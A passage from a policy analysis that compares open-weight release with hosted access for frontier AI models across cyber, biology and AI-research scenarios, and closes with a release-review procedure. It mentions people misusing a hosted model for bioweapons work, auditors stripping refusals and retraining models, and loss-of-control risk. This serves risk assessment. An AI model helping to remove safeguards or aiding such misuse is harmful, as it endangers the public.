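| Cyber, with open rivals a few months behind | How soon rivals publish; how fast defenders patch | Safeguarded open weights, after a short head start if defenders patch quickly | Rivals stop publishing, and misuse is severe |
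| Biology, with slow countermeasures | Chance of an irreversible disaster; few, identifiable defenders | Hosted access | An equally capable open model already exists |
| A state that already has a substitute | What defenders gain; how many other attackers there are | Safeguarded open weights | Defenders already have good hosted access |
| A small model well behind the frontier | What it adds to existing open models; value of local use | Open weights, possibly with minimal restriction | Retraining gives it a dangerous skill |
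| A model that speeds up AI research | Effect on rivals' next models; who has the chips | Hosted access, with outside auditors | Chips limit rivals so much that the weights barely help them |

#### Cyber with fast followers

Suppose adversaries and defenders each find substitutes at a rate of 3 a year, an average wait of four months. In the full model, safeguarded release scores −1.112, a three-month window −1.141 and hosted access −1.280. The window scores below safeguarded release because defenders take almost five months on average to deploy their protection. If they needed only five weeks, the window would score −1.093 and win.

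This treats the two groups' substitutes as separate events. But the most likely substitute is a single foreign open release, which would reach everyone on the same day, including opportunistic attackers. Suppose such a release arrives after four months on average and has the same effects as the developer's own release would have had. Hosted access then scores −1.116, immediate release −1.112 and a three-month window −1.102. The developer's choice hardly matters in this case, and matters much less than the speed of patching, because it shifts the open model's arrival by only a few months.

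Landolt and colleagues found a larger benefit from a head start, but in a case where the attacker had no substitutes, so their result applies best to a capability that rivals cannot soon match.

The foreign followers might stop releasing open weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that open weights have suited both Beijing and Chinese companies so far, but that limits may now be necessary. If the foreign releases stopped, withholding a model's weights would delay people's access to open weights of similar capability for much longer. With opportunistic misuse at 1.4, hosted access beats immediate release by 0.07 if an open substitute is four months away, and by 0.41 at the baseline substitution rates. An American developer therefore has to follow Chinese policy, because it affects how much the developer's own decision matters.

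#### Biology with slow countermeasures

Hosted access ranks first in the full model when the irreversible loss is raised to 2, with a score of −1.459. A two-year head start followed by release scores −1.874, and immediate safeguarded release scores −2.732. A head start does little for biology because two years is a short time to prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose. Hosted access would also exclude few defenders, since a provider can vet vaccine developers.

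Hosting a model also gives the company a chance to notice misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. But these people had made some progress with a hosted model before Anthropic stopped them, so a review should not estimate misuse under hosting at zero.

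An equally capable open model could reverse this conclusion, but the analyst would need to show that the two models perform equally well on the relevant biological tasks after both are retrained.

#### A state that already has a substitute

A release adds nothing to what this adversary can do, so it drops out of the comparison. Commey's condition for preferring safeguarded release to hosted access is then:

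other benefits gained + harm that defenders prevent − added misuse > ρ × irreversible loss

With the baseline values, the left side is 0.26 + 0.61 − 0.21, or about 0.65 a year, and the right side is 0.13. Release wins by 1.49 in total, more than twice its lead in the case where the adversary still has to find a substitute.

Release leads mostly because it helps defenders. If they already had good hosted access, so that release added nothing to their protection, the left side would fall to 0.05 and hosted access would win narrowly. The condition also fits a state better than it fits attackers in general. Reviewers who apply it because one government has the capability still need to count the criminal groups that don't.

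#### A small model well behind the frontier

If better open models already exist, one more adds little misuse and little irreversible loss. The choice is then between releasing it with safeguards and releasing it with minimal restrictions. Suppose the release adds only a tenth of the baseline misuse and a tenth of the defensive capability, and irreversibility is the same with or without safeguards. If the other benefits stay at their baseline values, minimally restricted release wins by 0.12. If those benefits also shrink to a tenth, safeguarded release wins by 0.04. The difference is small in both cases, so a review that takes little effort is reasonable.

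Open release is easiest to make routine in this scenario. The Manhattan Institute's proposal for scheduled American releases depends on finding models that are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. The institute concedes that the range of such models may be narrow. In the economic model from *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a company has more reason to publish when its quality lead over open rivals is small, so commercial incentives help somewhat.

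A model with a low overall score can still be strong at one skill, so the reviewers should test what it can do after retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

#### A model that speeds up AI research

Commey's function fits this scenario least well, because it takes the substitution rates as given, but publishing such a model could change them for every later model. Suppose release raises the rate at which adversaries get the next model from 1 to 1.5 a year, and that model is as useful to them as this one. In the simpler version, the extra access would reduce release's baseline lead of 0.64 by 0.22, or about a third. Later generations would add to this reduction, although defenders would get those models sooner too.

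Evidence on loss of control is thin, and some reviewers leave it out. Tse and colleagues exclude it from the risks they assess for open weights because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Excluding it is defensible for today's models, since closed developers can't reliably control theirs either. But waiting for evidence is a poor rule for a model that can do research, because people will already have the weights by the time the evidence appears.

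Astral Codex Ten's argument that a closed lead of about six months would limit the danger depends on that lead lasting. Publishing a research model is one of the things most likely to shorten it. Hosted access is therefore safer, but only if outsiders can inspect the model and how the developer uses it.

### What the model leaves out

Commey's model leaves out common shocks, which are events that supply several groups at once. The foreign release in the cyber scenario is a common shock, and allowing for it removed almost all of the difference between hosting and release. A leak to the public would have a similar effect.

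The model also doesn't account for partial substitutes such as GLM-5.3, which was good at building browser exploits but completed few long attacks. A better approach is to score each task separately and ask which ones an attacker needs.

Strategic reactions are missing too. Adversaries choose how hard to look for substitutes without responding to each other or to defenders, and rival developers don't react at all. In the race that Mladenovic and colleagues describe, one developer's decision to open its model changes what others gain from opening theirs. Regulation can also change developers' choices. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) considers developers that offer partly open models that don't meet the legal threshold for open source. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs*, a company with a large lead may try to slow its rivals by making the open-source community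 less efficient.

Some inputs stay fixed in all 2,048 combinations, including the discount rate and the number of defenders each policy reaches. The policies' ranking by non-security benefits is also fixed, except at the extreme where those benefits disappear. A discount rate of 0.10 would lower the threshold in the simpler version from 0.39 to about 0.18, which favors release. But someone who gives the future that much weight would probably also put a higher value on the irreversible loss, which favors hosting.

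Finally, a single number covers everything that could go wrong with a hosted provider, including surveillance, censorship, sudden withdrawal and political pressure, even though these problems need different remedies. For example, a service might protect its customers well from intruders but not at all from its own government.

### An ordered procedure for a release review

Reviewers can use this framework without trusting any of the baseline numbers. The steps below draw on recommendations from Commey, Tse and colleagues, and Zhang.

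1. Define the decision. The developer's release committee names the capability, the period and the policies it will compare. It also describes the attackers before anyone tests the model. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which stop them from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.
2. List substitutes for each group. The developer estimates how long each would wait if it withheld the model, and regulators supply what they know about foreign models and theft.
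3. Test the version that attackers would have. Auditors with full access to the weights remove the refusals, retrain the model and give it tools, then compare it with what each group can already use. Tse and colleagues suggest estimating the difference between the safeguarded and the altered model even before training, because that difference tends to grow with a model's size.
4. Measure how fast access becomes protection. Software maintainers and security teams record when they found a flaw, shipped a fix and got it installed. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July 2026 to sort flaws found with AI and pass them to defenders, could collect such records, though its announcement gave no results.
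5. Measure what safeguards deter and what they obstruct. Hosted providers have most of this evidence.
6. Count the benefits of openness and the costs of closedness. Customers, researchers and competition regulators should supply these estimates, since the developer has a commercial interest in them.
7. Score the policies, then change each input until another policy wins. The committee reports which inputs come closest to reversing the result and spends its remaining time on those.
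8. Decide, and publish the reasons along with the conditions for reopening the decision.

For the last step, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish a green model because its risk is acceptable even after someone alters it. They restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, and suspend the release of a red one until they have evaluated it again. The zones are a useful summary, but they mostly reflect risk, so the committee still has to weigh it against the benefits.

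Publishing the reasons for a release matters because there is no common standard for judging one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own rules, without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Outsiders could examine and dispute OpenAI's reasoning, but they had nothing similar to examine for the other two.

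Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. The table pairs each with the people best placed to collect it.

| Missing measurement | Who could collect it |
|---|---|
| Time sophisticated adversaries need to get an adequate substitute | Developers and government agencies |
| Time and cost for different defenders to get one and use it legally | Security groups and companies that use AI |
| Time from having a model to having tested protection in place | Software maintainers and security teams |
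| Number of attackers who act only because a public model is easy to get, and the harm they do | Regulators, from incident reports |
| Extra protection from wider participation, and the cost of turning capability into attack or defense | Security groups and independent researchers |
| How often hosted safeguards block defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether records can stay private | Hosted providers and their customers |

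The fourth is probably the hardest to collect and the sixth the easiest.

#### When to reopen a decision

Commey recommends a new review after the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people have removed its safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised protection. Tse and colleagues would also repeat the affected tests after any important change in the model's training data, training methods, design, tools or release method.

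If the weights are already public, the developer can respond to a new review only by helping others defend themselves, for example by warning them, paying for patches or asking hosting companies to remove altered copies. The committee should therefore plan those measures before it releases the weights.

#### Signs of a bad analysis

An outsider can spot many poor reviews without rerunning the numbers. These are common signs:

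- The reviewers write that withholding "buys time" but don't identify the group that has to wait.
- They give the length of a head start but not the number of systems that defenders protected during it.
- They take equal benchmark scores as proof that everyone can already do the same things.
- They base the decision on capability alone. Two equally capable models can call for different policies if one has many substitutes and the other has none.
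- They count the same attack once as misuse and again as irreversible loss.
- They report which policy won but not by how much, or they quote a share of simulated settings as if it were a probability.
- They can't name a result that would have made them choose another policy.
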